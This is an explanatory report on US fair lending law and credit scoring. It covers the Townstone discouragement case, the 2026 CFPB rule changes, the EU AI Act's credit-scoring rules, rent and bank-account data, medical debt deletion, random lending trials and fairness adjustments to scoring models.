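A lender can avoid having to refuse people by discouraging them from applying. The Federal Reserve Board therefore banned this practice in 1975, although the act mentioned only people who apply for credit. The dispute over how far the ban should reach came to a decisive point in Chicago.

In 2020 the CFPB sued Townstone Financial, a Chicago mortgage company, over remarks on its radio show and podcast. In one, a host described the South Side from Friday to Monday as "hoodlum weekend". The bureau alleged that such comments would discourage Black people from applying. A district judge dismissed the case because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects "applicants", and listeners who never applied were not applicants. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Chicago reversed the dismissal. It held that the ban on discouraging prospective applicants was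 consistent with the act, which gives the bureau power to stop lenders from evading the law.

Townstone settled later that year for $105,000, so no court decided whether its remarks had broken the law. In 2025 the bureau, under new leadership, took Townstone's side and asked the judge to undo the settlement, but the judge refused.

The 2026 rule makes a case like this much harder to bring. The test used to be whether a statement would discourage a reasonable person from applying because of a protected trait. Now a statement violates the rule only if the lender knows, or has reason to know, that it would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of such a trait. A Black listener might take the "hoodlum weekend" remark to mean that Townstone's hosts looked down on her neighborhood, but not that the company would charge her more.

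The CFPB says the old ban discouraged lenders from speaking about matters of public interest. Its new examples of permitted statements include support for the local police and advice to check a neighborhood's crime statistics before buying. Some commenters complained that these examples would allow remarks much like Townstone's. A lender still may not announce that it prefers customers of one race.

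The rule also excludes decisions about where to open branches or advertise. Advertising only in white suburbs therefore does not violate the ban, because encouraging one group no longer counts as discouraging another. One commenter pointed out that lenders have a further incentive to keep people from applying, since someone who never applies does not appear in HMDA data as a refusal.

### What applicants can still use

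On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts. They are challenging all three changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center. The Center and the Legal Defense Fund represent the plaintiffs. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

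Whatever happens in that case, the Chicago buyer can still bring a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act, because she applied for a mortgage. She would have to show that a particular policy caused the disparity. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision, unequal approval rates alone are not enough. The Act would not cover a car loan, even if the same lender refused her one using the same kind of score. She also cannot count on federal agencies to bring a case for her, because an executive order of April 2025 made it national policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

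The CFPB's rule changes what counts as discouragement under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It does not affect the Fair Housing Act's ban on discrimination, which still covers intentional redlining, including the kind of claim HUD made against Associated Bank.

State law may fill some of the gap for other loans. In September 2026, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states said in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that unjustified disparate impact remains illegal under civil rights laws and that federal agencies cannot rewrite statutes. Illinois joined the guidance, but Wisconsin did not. The document creates no new rights, so an applicant's protection depends on her state's laws and on whether officials enforce them.

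In its 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest, Massachusetts alleged, among other things, that one of the company's models had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants because it used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. That average can be accurate and still count against a graduate who has never missed a payment. Earnest denied the allegations.

### The European approach

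The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 sets rules for credit scoring that apply before anyone is refused a loan. It classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Developers must check their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and they may use data on ethnicity if they strictly need it to find and correct such bias. American lenders mostly lack this data outside the mortgage market. Lenders in the EU must assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it, and a person it harms can ask for an explanation of its role in the decision.

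The act sets no limit on how far approval rates may differ between groups. To challenge a difference, an applicant would rely on older EU law, which prohibits neutral practices that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage unless they are an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A European version of the buyer's case would also depend mainly on whether the lender could justify its score, regardless of how her grandparents had been treated.

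The act's requirements for credit scoring were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the EU's member states and Parliament provisionally agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027.

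## What can repair the data

Different defects in the data need different remedies. Records of rent payments can fill an empty credit file, for instance, but they cannot show whether applicants who were refused loans would have repaid them.

| Defect | Remedy | What the lender learns |
|---|---|---|
| No file, an unscored record or a thin file | Reporting rent, using bank-account data | How the applicant pays rent or manages her money |
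| A file that shows mostly unpaid bills | Deleting medical or small utility debts | Nothing new |
| No outcomes for refused applicants | Lending to a few of them at random | How often they repay |
| A model with an avoidable racial gap | Reweighting, fairness constraints, searching for a better model | Nothing new, unless the search adds data |

### Reporting rent

When a landlord or a reporting service sends rent payments to a credit bureau, the rent appears in the tenant's file as another account. The standard FICO score requires an account at least six months old and some activity in the past six months, while VantageScore requires only one month of history (Toh, 2026, *Building Credit with Rent Data*). A tenant with no loans can therefore get a score from rent alone, if the lender uses a version of the score that counts rent. VantageScore first offered such a version in 2013 and FICO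 in 2014.

Landlords can report either on-time rent payments alone or missed payments as well. Reporting missed payments matters little to tenants who always pay on time, but it can lower the credit scores of those who don't.

A study simulated adding rent records to the credit files of more than 9,000 federally assisted households in Cook County, Louisville and Seattle. In one scoring model, the share of tenants without a score fell from 49 to 7 percent, according to HUD's *First-of-its-kind study examines reporting rent payments to credit reporting agencies* (2020). Many tenants still had subprime scores, which are too low for most mainstream lenders. When the simulation included missed rent, scores rose for 23 or 61 percent of tenants, depending on the scoring model, according to the credit bureaus' trade association, CDIA.

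In an earlier simulation, the New York City Comptroller's *Making Rent Count* estimated that scores would rise for 76 percent of tenants who chose to report their rent and fall for 6 percent. Only 19 percent would gain 11 points or more. Tenants without a score had more to gain. Among those with rents under $2,000, up to 28.7 percent would get a first score, averaging 700.

The Urban Institute, a research organization, tested rent reporting in a randomized trial. Its partners included TransUnion and the rent-reporting company Esusu, according to GlobeSt's *Rent reporting emerges as a must have amenity for credit conscious renters* (2025). Tenants volunteered, and only their on-time payments counted. The researchers randomly chose some tenants to start reporting immediately and others four months later.

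*Rent Reporting Can Positively Impact Credit Visibility and Credit Scores Among Renters* (Harati, 2025) describes a trial with 269 renters in six subsidized properties. Rent reporting raised the share with a credit score by 12 percentage points and the likelihood of a score above 601 by 25 percent. These estimates are imprecise because the trial was small. If its two groups were equal in size and about 80 percent of renters had a score, the margin of error on the 12-point gain would be roughly 10 points either way. The trial was also short and overlapped with pandemic rental assistance, which may have helped tenants pay on time.

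Larger figures from the industry are less informative. TransUnion found that scores rose for 79 percent of participating renters, according to GlobeSt's *TransUnion finds rising demand for rent payment reporting as scores improve* (2025). Without a comparison group, this figure does not show how many scores would have risen anyway.

Rent reporting seems to do little for people who already have good scores. Urban Institute researcher Daniel Teles told Axios in *Rent reporting surges for Arizona tenants* (2025) that it can lift scores below 500 to a "fair" level, but that its effect on decent scores remains unclear.

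### Whose score could fall

Toh used a 2024 Federal Reserve survey to estimate how many renters might benefit. The survey did not include people's credit files, so Toh assumed that renters who rated their own credit as fair or worse, or gave no rating, had little or no credit history. Renters with "unmet credit needs" wanted mainstream credit but did not get all they wanted, did not apply for it, or used lenders outside the mainstream.

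| | All renters | Renters with unmet credit needs |
|---|---|---|
| Probably a low score or none, and no missed rent | 43% | 48% |
| Probably a low score or none, and some missed rent | 17% | 31% |
| Probably a high score | 40% | 21% |

The people who most need credit are therefore more likely to have missed rent. If landlords reported missed rent as well as paid rent, many people in the second row could get lower scores. The number in the first row is probably too high, because some people with low scores have long credit histories full of missed payments, and adding rent data would change their scores less.

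Reporting missed rent could also widen racial gaps. In September 2020, about one in four Black renters said they were behind, compared with one in nine white renters, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Even the Catch 22s Come with Catch 22s* (2022). The pandemic made that month unusual, but reports of missed rent could still add to the late payments that already account for most of the gap in scores. Landlords also use credit reports to screen tenants, so a missed payment could keep someone from getting an apartment as well as a loan.

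Reporting only on-time payments avoids some of this harm, but it gives lenders less information. Suppose a tenant pays rent on time in 10 of 12 months. Her file shows 10 good payments and two blank months, which could mean that she missed rent, moved, or had a landlord who forgot to report. If lenders ignore the blanks, they cannot distinguish her risk from that of someone who stopped using the service for two months. If they treat the blanks as missed payments, she loses the protection that on-time-only reporting was meant to provide.

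VantageScore says on-time rent data from Esusu helped its newest score identify 11 percent more defaults. Both companies stand to gain from wider rent reporting. No independent study appears to have tested whether rent data improve predictions for Black renters.

Most renters still do not have their rent reported. Fannie Mae says its pilot to change this ran from September 2022 to June 2025 and paid for 12 months of reporting on-time rent payments at participating apartment buildings. California requires many landlords to offer to report on-time payments, but tenants must opt in.

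### Bank-account data

Bank account records, which lenders call cash-flow data, show income, savings and spending that credit files leave out. They can show whether a person with no loans regularly runs out of money before payday, and they can include rent payments that her landlord never reports to credit bureaus.

Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, tested these data on loans and cards opened in 2018 and 2019. They combined one bureau's credit files with bank records and trained models to predict default within 12 months. Their employer, the nonprofit FinRegLab, received funding for the study from JPMorgan Chase and Capital One.

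The table compares logistic regression with XGBoost, a machine learning method, for two groups: Black and Hispanic consumers combined, and white consumers. The approval rates come from a simulation in which a lender accepts anyone with a predicted default risk of 3 percent or less.

| Method and data | AUC: Black or Hispanic | AUC: white | Approved: Black or Hispanic | Approved: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
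| Logistic regression, credit files | 0.846 | 0.870 | 56.7% | 69.0% |
| Logistic regression, credit files and bank data | 0.848 | 0.874 | 56.7% | 69.6% |
| Machine learning, credit files | 0.871 | 0.885 | 60.2% | 71.5% |
| Machine learning, credit files and bank data | 0.874 | 0.886 | 60.7% | 71.9% |

Switching from logistic regression to machine learning helped much more than adding bank data. With logistic regression, bank data slightly improved predictions for both groups but widened the approval gap from 12.3 to 12.9 percentage points. With machine learning, bank data narrowed the gap by only 0.1 points.

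Adding bank data to the machine learning models also lowered the approval rate for people with incomes of $51,000 or less, from 43.0 to 42.0 percent. It reduced the share of eventual defaulters whom the lender would have approved from 5.9 to 5.4 percent. Some people in this group avoided a loan they would not have repaid, while others may have lost one they could have afforded. For people with recent serious credit problems, approvals rose from 13.1 to 15.0 percent.

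These results provide little evidence about people with the emptiest files, for whom bank data should matter most. Of about 425,000 consumers, only about 2,000 had no conventional score, and about 3,000 had a score but two or fewer accounts. The researchers considered these groups too small to analyze. Everyone in the data had also opened a new account, so the study is missing the same outcomes as a lender's own records.

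A model that used only bank data had an AUC of 0.799, well below the models with credit files, but it could still help a lender that would otherwise know almost nothing about an applicant. Zhao and Cochran estimate that bank data could produce scores for 18 to 40 million people without robust credit histories. That range is based on the CFPB's old percentages for 2010. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) counts only 32 million adults without a score, so the upper figure is too high.

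A rough recalculation gives a smaller range. About 6.4 percent of adults, or 16.5 million people, have no bank account. If none of them has a credit score, bank data could help at most 15.5 million of the 32 million people without scores. If instead 80 percent of the 32 million have usable accounts, it could help about 26 million.

### Newer scores for mortgages

Rent can now affect the score behind a federally backed mortgage because the Federal Housing Finance Agency decided to let all approved lenders use VantageScore 4.0. The change is recent, and in July 2026 an Urban Institute paper that Ellman (2026) summarizes still described the score as in a pilot phase.

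The new score can help an applicant whose file is too short for Classic FICO or includes reported rent. An applicant whose landlord does not report rent gains nothing from the rent feature. Fewer landlords may be reporting rent, although more tenants are reporting it themselves, according to National Mortgage News' *Tenant self-reporting grows as GSEs add rent-based score* (2025).

A newer formula does not remove the racial gap in scores. Bakker and colleagues used VantageScore 4.0, which scores more people and ignores medical debt, and found that Black people's scores in 2020 still averaged 98 points lower than white people's. Those two changes therefore leave most of the gap in place. The result does not show how the formula would perform with fuller credit files, because few people's rent payments were reported then.

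Having two scores could also make lending less accurate if lenders can choose the higher one for each loan. If each score has independent random error with a standard deviation of 20 points, the higher of the two would overstate an applicant's creditworthiness by about 11 points on average. Lenders could compensate by raising their cutoffs, but that would hurt applicants who have only one score.

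It is too early to judge the change by its results, because borrowers approved with the new score have had little time to default.

### Deleting medical debts

In April 2023 the three national credit bureaus stopped reporting medical debts in collection below $500. This removed at least one debt from the files of 22.8 million people, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Credit and the Removal of Medical Collections from Credit Reports*. To predict the effect, the CFPB looked at people whose medical collections had disappeared from their files between 2012 and 2020. Their scores rose by an average of 25 points in the first quarter afterward.

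A later study, *The Effects of Deleting Medical Debt from Consumer Credit Reports* (Duarte, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026), found almost no gain from the 2023 change. It compared people with debts just below $500 to people with debts just above it. Someone with a $490 debt should otherwise resemble someone with a $510 debt, so a sudden difference between them is probably due to the deletion. The deletion cut reported medical collections by 61 percent, but the study found no evidence of benefits over two years. Credit scores differed by only 0.7 points, with a plausible range from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 6, according to the Lown Institute's *The paradox of medical debt relief*.

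The CFPB's larger figure may partly reflect other improvements in people's finances. A debt can disappear because someone has paid it, and a person who catches up on one bill may be catching up on others. The comparison at $500 avoids this problem, but it applies mainly to people with debts near that amount. It may not apply to someone whose only negative entry was an $80 debt.

Deleting these debts is also likely to change little because some lenders had already stopped counting them. VantageScore dropped medical debt from its calculations in January 2023, according to Medical Xpress (2023), and Desktop Underwriter does not use medical collections, so the deletions cannot change the results of either system.

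Forgiving medical debts does not seem to help much either. *The Effects of Medical Debt Relief* (Kluender, Mahoney and colleagues, 2024) reports two randomized experiments with a charity that buys medical debt and forgives it. From 2018 to 2020, the experiments forgave debts owed by 83,401 people, with a total face value of $169 million. On average, this had no effect on people's access to credit or their financial distress.

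The main objection to deleting negative entries is that lenders lose useful information. *Why Addition Is Better Than Subtraction* (Turner, Walker and Moore, 2021) simulated the deletion of all negative data from 10 million credit records and found that average scores rose. But lenders that can no longer see old defaults may raise their cutoffs for everyone, so higher scores may not lead to more loans.

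This objection is weak for medical debt. Duarte and colleagues built scoring models with and without medical debts and found that debts of any size added very little to the predictions. In an earlier version of the paper (Duarte, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025), they also looked for harm to people whose predicted risk rose when other people's medical debts were removed, and found none.

The CFPB issued a rule in January 2025 to remove all medical debt from credit reports. A federal court in Texas struck it down on July 11, 2025, at the joint request of the bureau and the industry groups that had sued. The court agreed that the rule exceeded the bureau's authority and conflicted with the Fair Credit Reporting Act, according to the CFPB's *Prohibition on Creditors and Consumer Reporting Agencies Concerning Medical Information (Regulation V)*.

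More than a dozen states have their own bans on medical debt in credit reports. The judge who blocked the federal rule suggested that federal law might override these bans, but the case did not decide that question, according to the Lown Institute's *CFPB rule to remove medical debt from credit reports blocked in court*. Some doctors and debt collectors warn that hospitals may ask patients to pay before treatment if unpaid bills no longer affect credit reports.

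### Small phone and utility debts

Unpaid phone and utility bills are the most common early delinquencies, so deleting them could affect more young adults than deleting medical debts. The evidence for deleting phone and utility bills is weaker, because the studies of medical debt do not show whether a missed phone bill predicts default on a loan.

A scoring company could test whether small phone and utility debts help predict mortgage defaults by training two models on the same borrowers, one using data on these debts and one without it, and comparing their predictions. It should not count another unpaid phone bill as a default, since old phone debts might then seem useful only because they predict new ones. If these debts barely helped to predict mortgage defaults, the company could reduce their weight without making lenders' decisions much worse.

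Deletion also doesn't add the payments missing from a file. The tenant described earlier paid 119 of her 120 rent and phone bills, but her file showed only the one she missed. If the bureau deletes that entry, her file is empty and she may have no score. A lender could see that the missed bill was unusual if the bureau added the other 119 payments.

### Lending to a random few

A lender has to lend to some applicants it would normally refuse to find out whether it refuses too many. Monedo randomly approved applicants at every level of risk, and two-thirds of them defaulted. A lender can spend much less by choosing only from applicants just below its cutoff.

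Suppose a lender earns $100 on a small loan that is repaid and loses $900 on one that defaults, so it breaks even at a default risk of 10 percent. Each year it refuses 5,000 applicants whose default risk its model predicts to be about 11 percent. It now lends to 400 of them, chosen at random. The table shows what happens if their true risk is lower than, equal to or higher than the prediction.

| True default risk | Defaults among the 400 | Profit or loss on the trial | Yearly profit or loss from then lending to all 5,000 |
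|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 28 | +$12,000 | +$150,000 |
| 11% | 44 | −$4,000 | −$50,000 |
| 15% | 60 | −$20,000 | −$250,000 |

If the model is right, the trial costs the lender $4,000. If the true risk is 7 percent, the lender learns that it has been turning away 4,650 people a year who would have repaid. The largest loss in the three cases is $20,000, and in that case the lender has better evidence for continuing to refuse these applicants.

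A larger trial tells the lender more. If 28 of 400 borrowers default, the estimated risk is 7 percent, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. The true risk is probably between 4.5 and 9.5 percent, so the lender can be fairly confident that it is below the break-even point. If 7 of 100 default, the estimate is still 7 percent, but the true risk could plausibly be 12 percent.

A trial large enough to test the cutoff overall may be too small to test it for one group. If 80 of the 400 borrowers are Black, the margin of error for them is about 5.6 percentage points. Outside the mortgage market, the lender would also have to estimate which borrowers are Black.

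The lender must choose these borrowers at random, because loan officers would tend to pick the safest ones. Even then, the results apply only to people near the cutoff, not to people with much lower scores or people who never apply.

Borrowers bear part of the harm, because between 28 and 60 people in this example end up with a default on their credit reports. The lender could reduce the harm by offering smaller loans, but repayment of a $500 loan is weak evidence about whether someone could repay $5,000.

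### Changing the model

Developers can also change how the model uses the data without changing the data themselves. Reweighting the training data barely narrowed the accuracy gap in Blattner and Nelson's tests, but it can greatly change who gets a loan.

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested several adjustments on 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe. Without adjustment, a neural network had an AUC of 0.792, and the approval rate for a disadvantaged group was 58 percent of the rate for others. Reweighting raised that ratio to 85 percent and lowered the AUC by 0.011. Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to infer each applicant's group from the first model's predictions, and penalizes the first model when the second is correct. It raised the ratio to 84 percent, with an AUC of 0.765.

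These adjustments added no information to the applicants' files. The lower AUC means the adjusted models were somewhat worse at ranking people by risk. A lender might accept a less accurate ranking in exchange for a smaller gap, but the adjustment does not show that the newly approved applicants were safer than the original model had predicted.

Suppose 100 people have identical files, each with one credit card opened six months ago, and 15 of them will default. A fairness constraint can make the lender approve all 100, but it cannot identify the 15 who will default. Now suppose that rent records show 80 of the 100 pay on time, and that 8 of those 80 will default. A lender that accepts a default risk of up to 10 percent can approve the 80 without a fairness constraint. It still turns away 13 people who would have repaid, but it avoids 7 of the 15 defaults.

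Adjustments work best when developers know how the bias entered the data. Tenev, who added artificial bias to real mortgage decisions, also tested ways to remove it. One method trains a model with ethnicity included, then predicts each applicant's result as if she belonged to each group and averages the predictions:

adjusted prediction = *s* × prediction if Hispanic + (1 − *s*) × prediction if not,

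where *s* is the Hispanic share of applicants, 7.2 percent in these data. Suppose the model gives an applicant a 30 percent chance of denial if she is Hispanic and 10 percent if she is not. Her adjusted chance is 0.072 × 30 + 0.928 × 10, or about 11.4 percent, whatever her actual ethnicity.

This can remove bias that depended directly on ethnicity. It fails if past lenders instead refused everyone in certain neighborhoods because Hispanic people lived there. The model would then attribute the refusals to location, so changing an applicant's ethnicity in the calculation would make little difference. Tenev found that the methods recovered some of the original decisions, but that the results depended on whether the bias worked through a substitute for ethnicity, such as location. Tenev could check this because the original decisions were available. A lender with biased records has no such decisions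 to compare against, and its lawyers would also have to decide whether it may use ethnicity to make the adjustment.

Equal average approval rates can hide unequal treatment within a racial group. *Black Loans Matter* (Weber, Botros and colleagues, 2020) gives a hypothetical example in which a lender approves 80 percent of one type of Black applicant and 20 percent of another, but 60 and 40 percent of similar white applicants. If the two types are equally common within each race, both races have an approval rate of 50 percent. A lender could produce this result by favoring applicants from wealthy Black neighborhoods and refusing more of those from poorer ones. The lender would pass a test of equal approval rates even though poorer Black applicants did worse than similar white applicants.

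Weber and colleagues propose requiring models to treat similar applicants similarly, which would expose this problem, but someone must decide which applicants count as similar. If past discrimination left one applicant with less savings than another, a rule that counts savings will treat them as different. Ignoring savings would avoid this but discard a fact that affects repayment.

A search for a less discriminatory alternative avoids some of these choices by comparing whole models. The lender trains several models with different inputs or methods, then looks for one that predicts about as well with a smaller gap. In Zhao and Cochran's results, machine learning with credit files and bank data was more accurate for both groups than logistic regression on credit files alone, and it narrowed the approval gap from 12.3 to 11.2 points. A lender that switched could therefore improve its predictions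 and slightly reduce the disparity, but most of the gap would remain.

### Special purpose credit programs

Some lenders use special purpose credit programs to relax their usual standards or give applicants money toward a purchase. A grant changes the applicant's finances as well as the lender's decision. A $12,000 grant toward the Chicago buyer's down payment would lower her loan from 90 to 85 percent of the house's value, giving her more equity to protect her if prices fell.

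These programs could also produce some of the missing repayment data, since they lend to people whom ordinary standards exclude. But independent evidence on their results is scarce, and no published evaluation appears to compare participants' defaults with those of similar people outside a program. Loan counts show how many people a program reached, but not whether those people kept their homes or would have found a loan elsewhere.

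Participants are not a random sample of refused applicants either. They often have to seek out the program, and some receive grants or counseling that help them repay. Even if 95 percent repay, a lender could not assume that people with the same credit scores would repay without that help. It could learn more by choosing participants at random when too many eligible people apply, then following the credit records of all those applicants. For-profit lenders have not been allowed to use race to decide who qualifies since July 2026, so new evidence will have to come mainly from programs with other criteria, such as a first home purchase or a low income.
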